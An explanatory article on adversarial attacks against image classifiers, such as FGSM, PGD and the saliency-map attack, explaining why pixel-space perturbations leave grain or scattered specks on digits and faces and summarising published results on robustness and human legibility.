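# Why pixel-space adversarial attacks leave noisy, repeating patterns, and how semantic adversarial images differ

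## What is an adversarial image, and how is an attack on a classifier set up?

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives it the wrong label even though its correct label hasn't changed. For example, a classifier might label an altered picture of a handwritten 3 as an 8, while people still read it as a 3. Researchers make these images to find out how easily classifiers fail and to train more robust ones. Many of their methods are pixel-space attacks, which choose the change to each pixel value directly and often leave visible grain, specks or grids. Other methods produce semantic adversarial images by changing something a person could name, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the smile on a face. Any flaws in these images look quite different.

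The study of adversarial images took its present form in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too slight for people to notice could make strong neural networks mislabel pictures. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as strong, left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The effect of a change therefore depends much less on its size than on which pixels go up, which go down, and by how much relative to one another.

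Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the idea back to work on spam filters, where senders added characters to a message to get it past the filter, and to an early gradient-based attack on handwritten digits, whose results a person could easily tell from the originals. The 2013 attacks were new because people could not see the change. The weakness has lasted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies it in convolutional networks, the type most closely associated with image recognition.

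### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of h × w values between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so its list has 3 × h × w values. A grey 28 × 28 digit is therefore a list of 784 numbers, and a 178 × 218 colour portrait is a list of 116,412. The perturbation is the difference between the altered list and the original, value by value, so it has the same length. It can be shown as a picture, usually after amplifying it.

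The classifier is a function from this list to a list of scores, one for each class, so ten for digits. In most networks a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. An attack only needs to put a wrong class slightly ahead of the correct one. If an image of a 3 scores 0.90 for "3" and 0.06 for "8", the attack succeeds once the score for "8" is slightly higher than the score for "3".

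Most attackers use a gradient to decide how to change an image. They calculate it from the loss (J), a number that is low when the network gives the correct label a high score. The loss depends on the network's weights (θ), the image (x) and the correct label (y). During training, developers keep the images fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write as ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Backpropagation produces both this gradient and the one used in training, so the attacker needs little compute to calculate it.

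Suppose the input gradient at some pixel is 2. Brightening that pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.02. If the gradient is −2, darkening the pixel by 0.01 has that effect. For small changes one can add up these contributions over the whole image:

new loss ≈ old loss + (gradient at pixel 1 × change at pixel 1) + (gradient at pixel 2 × change at pixel 2) + …

The approximation is only good close to the original image, because the gradient changes as the pixels change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it to take one full-sized step, moving every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed range around the original, PGD moves it back into that range.

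### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

There are two common ways to state the task. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label while all values stay between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve directly. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, they minimised a sum instead:

c × (squared distance from the original) + (loss for the chosen wrong label)

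Increasing c keeps the picture closer to the original, but if c is too large, the label may not change. A small c changes the label with a larger perturbation. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the image closest to the original that still changes the label.

Alternatively, the attacker sets a limit in advance, for instance epsilon (ε), the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and increases the loss as much as possible within that limit. This choice affects how the image looks, because a search for the smallest change can stop early, while FGSM uses the full limit even when half of it would have been enough to change the classification.

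A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Yuan and colleagues point out that in face recognition, a targeted attacker tries to pass for a specific authorised person, while an untargeted attacker only tries to avoid being recognised as themselves. Untargeted attacks are easier because there are more ways to succeed. Targeted attacks also vary in difficulty, since making a classifier read a 4 as a 9 is much easier than making it read a 4 as a 0. Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

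Attacks also differ in how much of the network the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) concede that the black-box setting is more realistic, but they consider white-box tests important because these measure the worst case. Adversarial images made for one network often fool another, so a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting images on the real target.

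Researchers usually judge an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. According to Yuan and colleagues, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels strongly, reached 97% while altering about 4% of the input values per image. The amount of change matters as much as the success rate, because any attack can reach 100% if it may replace the whole image. Mistakes that the classifier would have made anyway can also inflate the rate. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest-target attack needs no change in 20% of cases. The success rate also doesn't measure whether an altered digit looks clean or dirty.

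Success rates also depend on how the classifier was trained. Adversarial training means training a classifier on correctly labeled adversarial images that are generated against it throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using FGSM at ε = 0.25. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network on images with random noise, adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, so training on random noise barely helped, even though adversarial perturbations may look like noise to people.

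The 17.9% figure made the training look more effective than it was. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, other researchers soon found that this kind of training worked partly by making the gradient misleading (gradient masking), which some other attacks can get around. Later versions train on PGD images for this reason. A success rate applies only to one attack against one classifier trained in one way.

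### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Attackers mostly define a "small" perturbation using one of three norms. The L0 norm counts how many values have changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so limiting the change in each pixel to ε limits the L∞ norm to ε. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than values under L0, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values have changed.

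Take an image of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, that is, two black and two white.

| Altered image | Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0, 1, 1 | +0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8, 0, 1, 1 | +0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The upper two rows have the same L2 norm, although one changes every pixel slightly and the other changes a single pixel. The lower two rows are equal under L0, although a black pixel becomes dark grey in one and nearly white in the other.

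The gap is easy to see on a full-sized digit. Changing all 784 values by 0.25 mottles the whole image, while turning 49 black pixels fully white adds 49 white dots, yet both changes have an L2 norm of 7. (The changes reported by Szegedy and colleagues, about 0.06 per pixel, have an L2 norm of roughly 1.7.) The choice of norm therefore determines much of the image's appearance. A limit on L∞ tends to produce weak changes everywhere, while a limit on L0 tends to produce a few strong ones.

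None of the norms was designed to describe what people see. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others. Wiyatno and colleagues loosen the requirement by allowing "inconspicuous" adversarial images as well as "imperceptible" ones. In an inconspicuous image, the change may be visible as long as it does not arouse suspicion.

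### Digits, house numbers and faces

Three collections of images are especially useful for comparing how attacks look. MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, explain that the source images were pure black and white, and were scaled to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, then placed in a field of 28 × 28. Grey values occur only because the scaling smoothed the edges. Papers usually print the digits white on black. The box covers 400 of the 784 pixels, so almost half of every image is guaranteed to be empty background.

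SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, also has ten digit classes, but its digits come from photographs, so the images include paint, shadows and brickwork. TensorFlow lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and a further 531,131 images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels. Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) because software that could read handwriting almost perfectly was still far worse than people at reading digits in photographs.

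MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 face pictures of 10,177 people, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. An attacker can target a classifier trained to predict one of these attributes and choose another attribute to change.

The same perturbation looks different on each. An MNIST background has the value 0 everywhere, and values cannot fall below 0, so downward changes there disappear, while upward changes large enough to see leave grey marks on the black. The digit is still legible despite these marks. Goodfellow and colleagues justify their large ε of 0.25 by the fact that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink". After such an attack, a fully black pixel is at most 0.25 and a fully white one at least 0.75, so people can still tell them apart.

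Skin offers no such safety margin. Its pixel values lie in the middle of the range, so a perturbation can raise or lower them, and neighbouring pixels are so alike that even modest changes appear as grain. In colour images, the three values of a pixel can also change separately, which produces red, green or blue speckles. A change of 0.25 that leaves a digit legible would badly spoil a portrait. Distorted shapes are also harder to spot in digits, because handwriting varies so much that an oddly bent stroke passes as somebody's style, whereas most people notice immediately when an eye sits slightly too low. Stray marks are easy to see on a digit's flat black background, but a face exposes both kinds of error. Brickwork behind a house number can hide grain that would be visible on a face or a black background.

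### Altering pixels and altering what they depict

Suppose an image shows a handwritten 1 as a single upright stroke, 20 pixels tall, white on black. A pixel-space attack with ε = 0.25 treats the image as 784 numbers and changes each by at most a quarter of the range. The stroke keeps its position, width and slant, but patches of the background turn grey and parts of the stroke become duller. A person would still see a 1, though it would look like a bad photocopy.

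Suppose the attacker instead thickens the stroke by one pixel along its right side, turning twenty pixels from black to white. The change has an L0 norm of 20, an L2 norm of about 4.5 and an L∞ norm of 1, which is four times the first attack's limit of ε = 0.25. Yet the image looks cleaner than the first attack's, like a 1 drawn with a broader pen. If the classifier mislabels it, it is a semantic adversarial image. Attackers can make such changes by editing the picture or by moving a point in the latent space of a generative model. The point is a short list of numbers from which the model generates an image. An attack is unrestricted when its result does not have to stay within a fixed norm distance of an original image.

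When an attack can change each pixel only slightly, the attacker can usually assume that a 1 remains a 1. An unrestricted attack can thicken or bend the stroke, or add a bar at the top, until the drawing really is a 7 and a classifier that outputs "7" is correct. The attacker therefore has to ask people what they see to determine whether an unrestricted attack has succeeded.

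## What does the fast gradient sign method do to a digit or a face?

On a handwritten digit, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) mottles the black background with grey and dulls the stroke. On a face, a much smaller ε is usually enough to fool the classifier, and it leaves a fine grain that people may or may not notice.

### Deriving the formula

Goodfellow and colleagues derive the method from the linear approximation of the loss, in which each pixel contributes its gradient times its change. The attacker wants the sum of these contributions to be as large as possible, but no change may exceed ε in either direction. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can choose each change without considering the others. Where the gradient is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. A smaller step would only give away part of the increase.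 The whole perturbation is therefore

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where the sign function turns positive numbers into +1, negative numbers into −1, and leaves zero as it is. The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way, one pass of backpropagation is enough. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method's designers wanted speed and weren't looking for the smallest possible perturbation.

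A simple classifier shows why such small steps can have a large effect. Suppose it tells 3s from 7s by multiplying each of n pixels by a weight and adding up the products, with a positive score meaning "3". If the mean absolute weight is m, FGSM shifts the score by ε × m × n. For a digit with 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is

0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8

Each pixel changes the score by only 0.0125 on average, but together these changes lower it from 5 to −4.8. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, so the classifier's probability that the image is a 3 falls from 99.3% to 0.8%. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight at either 0.05 or −0.05, the score would typically shift by about 0.35, which is 28 times smaller than the attack's shift of 9.8.

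For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of pixels. In a colour portrait with 116,412 values and the same mean weight, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, would shift a linear score by about 23. A classifier for larger images would probably have smaller weights, which would offset some of this increase. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda whose values they changed by about 1/255. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that the network then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, and that the perturbation had to be amplified for print.

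Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many deep networks are close enough to linear for the method to work, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

### What the sign function discards

The input gradient contains a direction and a strength for each pixel, and FGSM discards the strength. A pixel with a gradient of 0.00001 changes as much as one with a gradient of 2, and a pixel stays the same only if its gradient is exactly zero. In an image of a digit, the empty corners therefore change as much as the stroke, even if those corners hardly affect the classification.

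The attacker can instead multiply the whole gradient by one constant, which preserves the relative sizes of the changes across pixels. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult call this the fast gradient value method in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016). The table compares the two methods on three pixels, with the raw gradient scaled so that its largest change is also 0.25.

| Pixel | Gradient | FGSM change | Raw-gradient change |
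|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the stroke | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Middle of the stroke | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Empty corner | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| Estimated rise in loss | | 0.7525 | 0.625 |
| L2 norm of the change | | 0.43 | 0.28 |

FGSM raises the loss more, as it must, because it is the best choice under an L∞ limit. But the corner pixel contributes only 0.0025 of the 0.7525, and changing it leaves a visible mark. The raw gradient achieves 83% of the increase with 65% of the L2 norm and leaves the corner practically black. (Under a limit on the L2 norm, the raw gradient is the best direction.)

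According to *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, FGSM perturbations cover almost the entire image, including the background, while raw-gradient perturbations are more focused and do less damage to the image's structure. The sign function thus explains why the pattern is equally strong everywhere, but not why neighbouring pixels so often receive opposite signs, which depends on the gradient itself.

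### Clipping on a black background

Adding ε can push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. Wiyatno and colleagues note that attackers in practice clip such values back to the nearest permitted one. On MNIST this matters a great deal, since most pixels are already at one end of the range. With ε = 0.25:

- A black pixel with a positive sign becomes 0.25, a dark grey.
- A black pixel with a negative sign would become −0.25, so clipping returns it to 0 and nothing changes.
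- A white pixel with a negative sign becomes 0.75, a light grey.
- A white pixel with a positive sign would become 1.25, so clipping returns it to 1.

If the signs are evenly split, about half of the background turns grey and half stays black. The background's average brightness rises from 0 to 0.125, and the stroke's falls from 1 to 0.875. This is why an attacked digit looks dirty and a little faded.

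Clipping also weakens the attack. If nearly every pixel is black or white and clipping removes half of the steps, the perturbation's L2 norm falls from 7 to about 5, and the shift of 9.8 in the earlier example falls to about 4.9. The score then drops from 5 to 0.1, so the classifier would still barely get the digit right.

Some implementations let the user decide whether to clip. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as an option in CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks. Without clipping, the classifier receives pixel values that no ordinary picture can contain. Plotting software may hide this by rescaling the values so that −0.25 appears as black and 1.25 as white. An untouched black pixel would then appear as a dark grey of about 0.17, and a black pixel raised by the attack as about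 0.33. Two papers can therefore print quite different-looking digits for the same attack.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several classifiers on MNIST at ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The network with the 89.4% error rate mentioned earlier was a maxout network, a deeper model built from nearly linear pieces, and its average confidence was 97.6%. They also trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

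For the logistic regression, the linear approximation is exact apart from clipping, so no other perturbation within the same L∞ limit can do more damage. The classifier is so simple that the perturbation is just the signs of its weights, yet Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people looking at it can't readily see any connection with 3s and 7s.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests its linear explanation by attacking a radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has learned. The network got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This supports the view that linear behaviour makes the other classifiers so confident in their mistakes, although the network's error rate is too high for it to be a solution.

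Goodfellow and colleagues defend this large ε by noting that people can easily read the nearly binary digits. The gap between black and white shrinks as ε grows and disappears at 0.5. At or above that limit, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this to criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That result only meant that FGSM had failed to find the obvious attack.

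### Grain on a face

Attackers use a much smaller ε on faces than on digits, often a few steps out of 255, because skin shows grain so easily.

Two neighbouring pixels on a cheek might have values of 0.70 and 0.71. With ε = 0.03, FGSM can raise the first to 0.73 and lower the second to 0.68, which increases their difference from 0.01 to 0.05. Two neighbouring pixels in an eyebrow might have values of 0.20 and 0.40. Their difference can grow from 0.20 to at most 0.26, which is much harder to notice among the hairs. Grain should therefore show first on cheeks and foreheads. In a colour image, if none of a pixel's three channel gradients is zero, FGSM also makes the pixel lighter or darker, or tints it red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow.

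If ε is small enough, people can't see these changes. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers for the 40 attributes in CelebA. They increased the step until the label changed, then searched for the smallest step that still worked, rather than using a fixed ε. One figure shows a young person whom the classifier labels "old" after the attack, along with the perturbation, magnified 50 times to make it visible. The perturbation comes from their own method, which follows the raw gradient of the classifier's score, but it shows how slight a successful change to a face can be.

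They also compared the raw-gradient method with FGSM on 1,000 faces, counting only adversarial images that stayed above a similarity threshold. Among images that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly, FGSM produced 8,345 adversarial images across all attributes, and the raw-gradient method produced 13,268. With networks trained using a different loss, the totals were 12,047 and 21,218. The sign function is not the only difference between the methods, since FGSM uses the gradient of the loss and the other method uses the gradient of the score. Still, this result would be expected if much of FGSM's visible change fell on pixels that hardly affect the classification. Success also varied widely between attributes. The attacks could change the "big nose" or "young" label for most faces, but they never worked for "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace".

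FGSM distorts images much more visibly at stronger settings. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) used it to stop FaceNet, a face recognition network, from matching a photograph to the person in it. To make the attack more effective, the researchers raised ε from the software's default of 0.01 to 0.08. The attack then succeeded in 99.96% of comparisons, but the altered faces had an average structural similarity to the originals of only 0.25, where 1 means identical. The paper's own method, which learns to alter mainly the eyebrows, eyes and nose, scored 0.95 and succeeded in 99.67% of comparisons. The paper shows original and altered photographs side by side and describes its own changes as hardly distinguishable compared with those of the other attacks.

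The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they used a strong setting for FGSM and did not tune it to keep the face as clean as possible. When they used FGSM to make one person pass for another, the average similarity was 0.48. The 0.25 is therefore a poor guide to how FGSM faces look in general, but it shows that an attack can have a high success rate and still badly degrade the face.

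### Many small steps

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which may already be out of date a quarter of the way along the step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) to deal with this. Like PGD, BIM takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and brings back any pixel that has changed too much, but it always starts at the original image.

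Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. For ε = 16, their rule gives 20 steps, enough for a pixel to change by the full 16 if the sign of its gradient stays the same.

The texture changes because a pixel's gradient can change sign between steps. Suppose an attacker takes 20 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.2. A pixel whose gradient is positive throughout ends up 0.2 brighter. If the gradient is positive in 12 steps and negative in 8, the pixel ends up only 0.04 brighter. FGSM would have moved both by the full 0.2. Repeated steps therefore produce many intermediate values, and the largest changes are where the gradient keeps the same sign. At ε = 32, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative perturbations are finer than FGSM's and don't always reach the limit. An attacker can refine them further by stopping as soon as the label changes, as in the version of BIM described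 in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019).

Increasing ε is a poor substitute for recalculating the gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives FGSM's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 out of 255. Making the perturbation sixteen times stronger therefore added a lot of grain but barely raised the error rate. Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy approached zero only as ε rose to 128, by which point people couldn't recognise the pictures either. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, which moves an image just across the nearest boundary between classes, needed perturbations five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and ten times smaller on ImageNet.

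The coarser FGSM pattern survives printing and photographing better than the BIM pattern. Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial images that had fooled a classifier with high confidence, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone, and gave the photographs to the classifier. At ε = 16, only 5.1% of the FGSM images stopped fooling it, compared with 60.0% of the BIM images. Printing and photographing apparently blur the finer adjustments that BIM depends on. An attacker who needs an image to survive a camera may therefore accept more visible noise.

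PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, takes the same kind of steps but starts from a random point within the limit. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were very similar, but the perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. Two runs on the same digit can therefore produce different patterns of specks that work almost equally well, and the exact position of a grey speck may depend more on the starting point than on the digit.

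### FGSM and PGD as tests

FGSM is useful as a quick first check, since a classifier that fails it can be called vulnerable without trying a stronger attack. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to recognise that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Such training can also produce misleading gradients, which an attacker can get around by taking a small random step before applying FGSM, as Wiyatno and colleagues describe. On one adversarially trained network, this worked better than two steps of BIM, even though the random step used up part of the permitted change.

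PGD is a harder test, and it becomes harder with more steps and more starting points. Mądry and colleagues trained one MNIST network on PGD images and attacked it at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

An ordinarily trained network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The adversarially trained network is clearly more robust, but testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with ε = 8 out of 255. Even PGD gives only an upper estimate of robustness, since another attack within the same limit might do more damage. A badly written attack can also make a classifier look robust, so Papernot and colleagues published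 standard implementations and asked researchers to report the version and settings they used.

Researchers also use these methods as baselines for newer attacks. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) compares FGSM, BIM and PGD with an attack that edits facial attributes. It runs PGD for 40 steps at ε = 8/255. Such settings affect how the images look at least as much as the choice of method does, because a larger ε makes any of these attacks look worse.

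## Why does the saliency-map attack leave isolated specks?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) leaves isolated specks because it is designed to change as few pixels as possible, and changing each one completely keeps that number lowest. On a handwritten digit, it typically turns a few dozen pixels white and leaves the rest unchanged. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016) and tested it on MNIST.

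### Choosing a pair of pixels

The attacker chooses a target class, for example "8" for an image of a 3, and then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each pixel affects each class.
2. Find the pair of pixels that, if brightened, would do most to favour the target over the other classes.
3. Add θ = 1 to both pixels, which makes them fully white.
4. Remove both from the search, so that they stay white.
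5. Stop if the classifier now outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit, or if no pixels are left to change.

Step 1 produces the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for every combination of pixel and class. For a digit image, it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries. The input gradient that FGSM uses has only 784, because it contains the derivatives of a single number, the loss.

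If brightening a pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs, the pixel's score is the product of the sizes of those two changes. Otherwise, its score is zero.

Papernot and colleagues use the outputs just before the softmax, because the softmax can make the derivatives extreme. Using these outputs also keeps the second condition from being redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the target's probability rises, the total for the other classes falls by the same amount. The outputs before the softmax have no fixed total, so brightening one pixel can raise all ten.

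Very few pixels meet both conditions alone, so the attack scores pairs. For pixels p and q, it adds up their effects on the target (α) and their effects on the other classes (β):

score = −α × β, if α > 0 and β < 0

Papernot and colleagues give an example of two pixels that only work together:

| | Effect on the target | Effect on the other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
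| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Pixel p fails on its own because it slightly raises the other classes' scores, and pixel q fails on its own because it slightly lowers the target's score. These small effects hardly matter when the two pixels' contributions are added.

JSMA chooses pixels using derivatives that are accurate only for small changes, even though it then moves those pixels across the whole range. It recalculates the Jacobian after each pair, so later choices account for earlier ones, but it never turns a white pixel back to black. A speck therefore stays in the image even if it turns out to contribute little.

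An attacker can also remove ink by setting θ = −1. The two conditions are then reversed, and the chosen pixels become black.

### Why the specks are bright and scattered

Suppose an attacker needs to shift a linear classifier's score by 5, and the image has 100 black pixels with a weight of 0.2 each. The attacker can turn 25 of them white (25 × 1 × 0.2 = 5) or raise all 100 by 0.25 (100 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 5). The white specks have an L0 norm of 25 and an L2 norm of 5, while the grey pixels have an L0 norm of 100 and an L2 norm of 2.5. An attacker who minimizes the number of changed pixels will therefore choose the white specks, and one who minimizes Euclidean distance will choose the faint grey. Papernot and colleagues found the same tradeoff on a real network, where the attack had to change more pixels when they reduced θ, the amount it changes each pixel.

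The specks are scattered because the score depends on the derivatives and has no term that increases when a pixel matches its neighbours. One pixel of a pair may therefore lie in a corner and the other beside the stroke. In handwriting, a white pixel usually has other white pixels next to it because a pen leaves a continuous line, but JSMA does nothing to preserve this pattern.

In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) write that attacks that limit the number of changed pixels typically make large changes, which mostly form small, isolated regions. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support this, and their method for repairing attacked images relies on it.

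Papernot and colleagues also noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for adversarial digits than for clean ones. A single white pixel on black adds 4 to this sum, one for each neighbour above, below, left and right, so 32 separate specks add 128. If FGSM turned a random half of an all-black image to a grey of 0.25, it would change about twelve times as many pixels, but the sum would be only about 47.

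### Results on digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misread each one as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. In a smaller demonstration with one image of each digit, the number of changed pixels ranged from 2 to 108.

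Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is plausible for an attack that can only add white, since a 1 or a 7 contains little of it and adding more cannot thin out a thick digit.

The 97% success rate also depends on the network. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack on a more accurate version of LeNet, where it succeeded 87.34% of the time on test images and changed an average of 44.6 pixels. On another version, with accuracy closer to the original's, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time.

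JSMA usually changes more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It finds an adversarial image, restores the pixel that contributes least to its original value and keeps it there, and repeats this until it can no longer find an adversarial image. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56, so more than half of JSMA's specks were avoidable. Carlini and Wagner still describe their own L0 changes to digits as visually noticeable, so a better search reduces the number of specks but doesn't eliminate them.

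Combey and colleagues reduced the number of changed pixels with less computation by changing the score used to choose them. JSMA gives every non-target class the same weight, even one whose probability is already zero. It also doesn't account for how much brighter a pixel can get, so it may choose one that is already nearly white. Their Taylor JSMA weights each class by its probability and each pixel by its distance from white. On the same test images, it succeeded 98.68% of the time and changed 35.5 pixels on average.

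Adversarial training can make the attack leave more specks on a digit. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 JSMA images to the training set, the attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, but it still usually worked, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

### Starting from a blank image, and removing ink

Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on a black image, once with each digit as the target. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels formed a recognisable digit. The researchers took this as evidence that the saliency map finds pixels that matter for each class, which would make the specks more meaningful than they look.

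Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, and none of the resulting digits was recognisable. (Their network labelled the black image "1" before they had changed anything.) An image therefore doesn't need to contain a digit's shape for a classifier to give it that digit's label. The shapes in the original experiment may show that the pixels JSMA selects have some connection with real digits, but the search that produced those shapes changes more pixels than it has to.

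Papernot and colleagues thought removing ink was harder to notice than adding it, though this was their own impression of the images. Unlike a white dot in an empty corner, a missing pixel at the edge of a stroke can pass for uneven handwriting. Removing ink also worked less often, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with 3.62% of pixels changed on average. They suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise the target. The attack also has far fewer pixels to change, since black background pixels can't get any darker.

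Wiyatno and colleagues later reported a 100% success rate on MNIST in both directions, with an average of 32.1 pixels changed when darkening and 34.8 when brightening. The low success rate in the original tests may therefore have had more to do with their set-up than with removing ink.

### Can people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each image, participants said whether it showed a digit and, if so, which one. The researchers ran three experiments whose group sizes add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

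- 74 participants saw 222 unaltered digits. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly.
- 184 participants saw 1,707 images with different numbers of pixels turned white. As long as no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, they recognised about 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above this threshold, they named only 71% correctly.
- 203 participants saw 5,355 images in which the strength of the change varied. They recognised 96% as digits and named 95% correctly. At full strength, accuracy was 90% for brightened pixels and 90.5% for darkened ones, while for changes of up to 0.7 in either direction it was about the same as for clean digits.

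The 14.29% threshold equals 112 pixels, the most the attack could change in the large experiment, because Papernot and colleagues had set a limit of 14.5%, which allows 56 pairs of pixels. The threshold doesn't show exactly where digits become illegible, because the next group of images covered everything from 14.29% to 100%. That group's average of 71% could reflect either a gradual decline in legibility or a sudden one.

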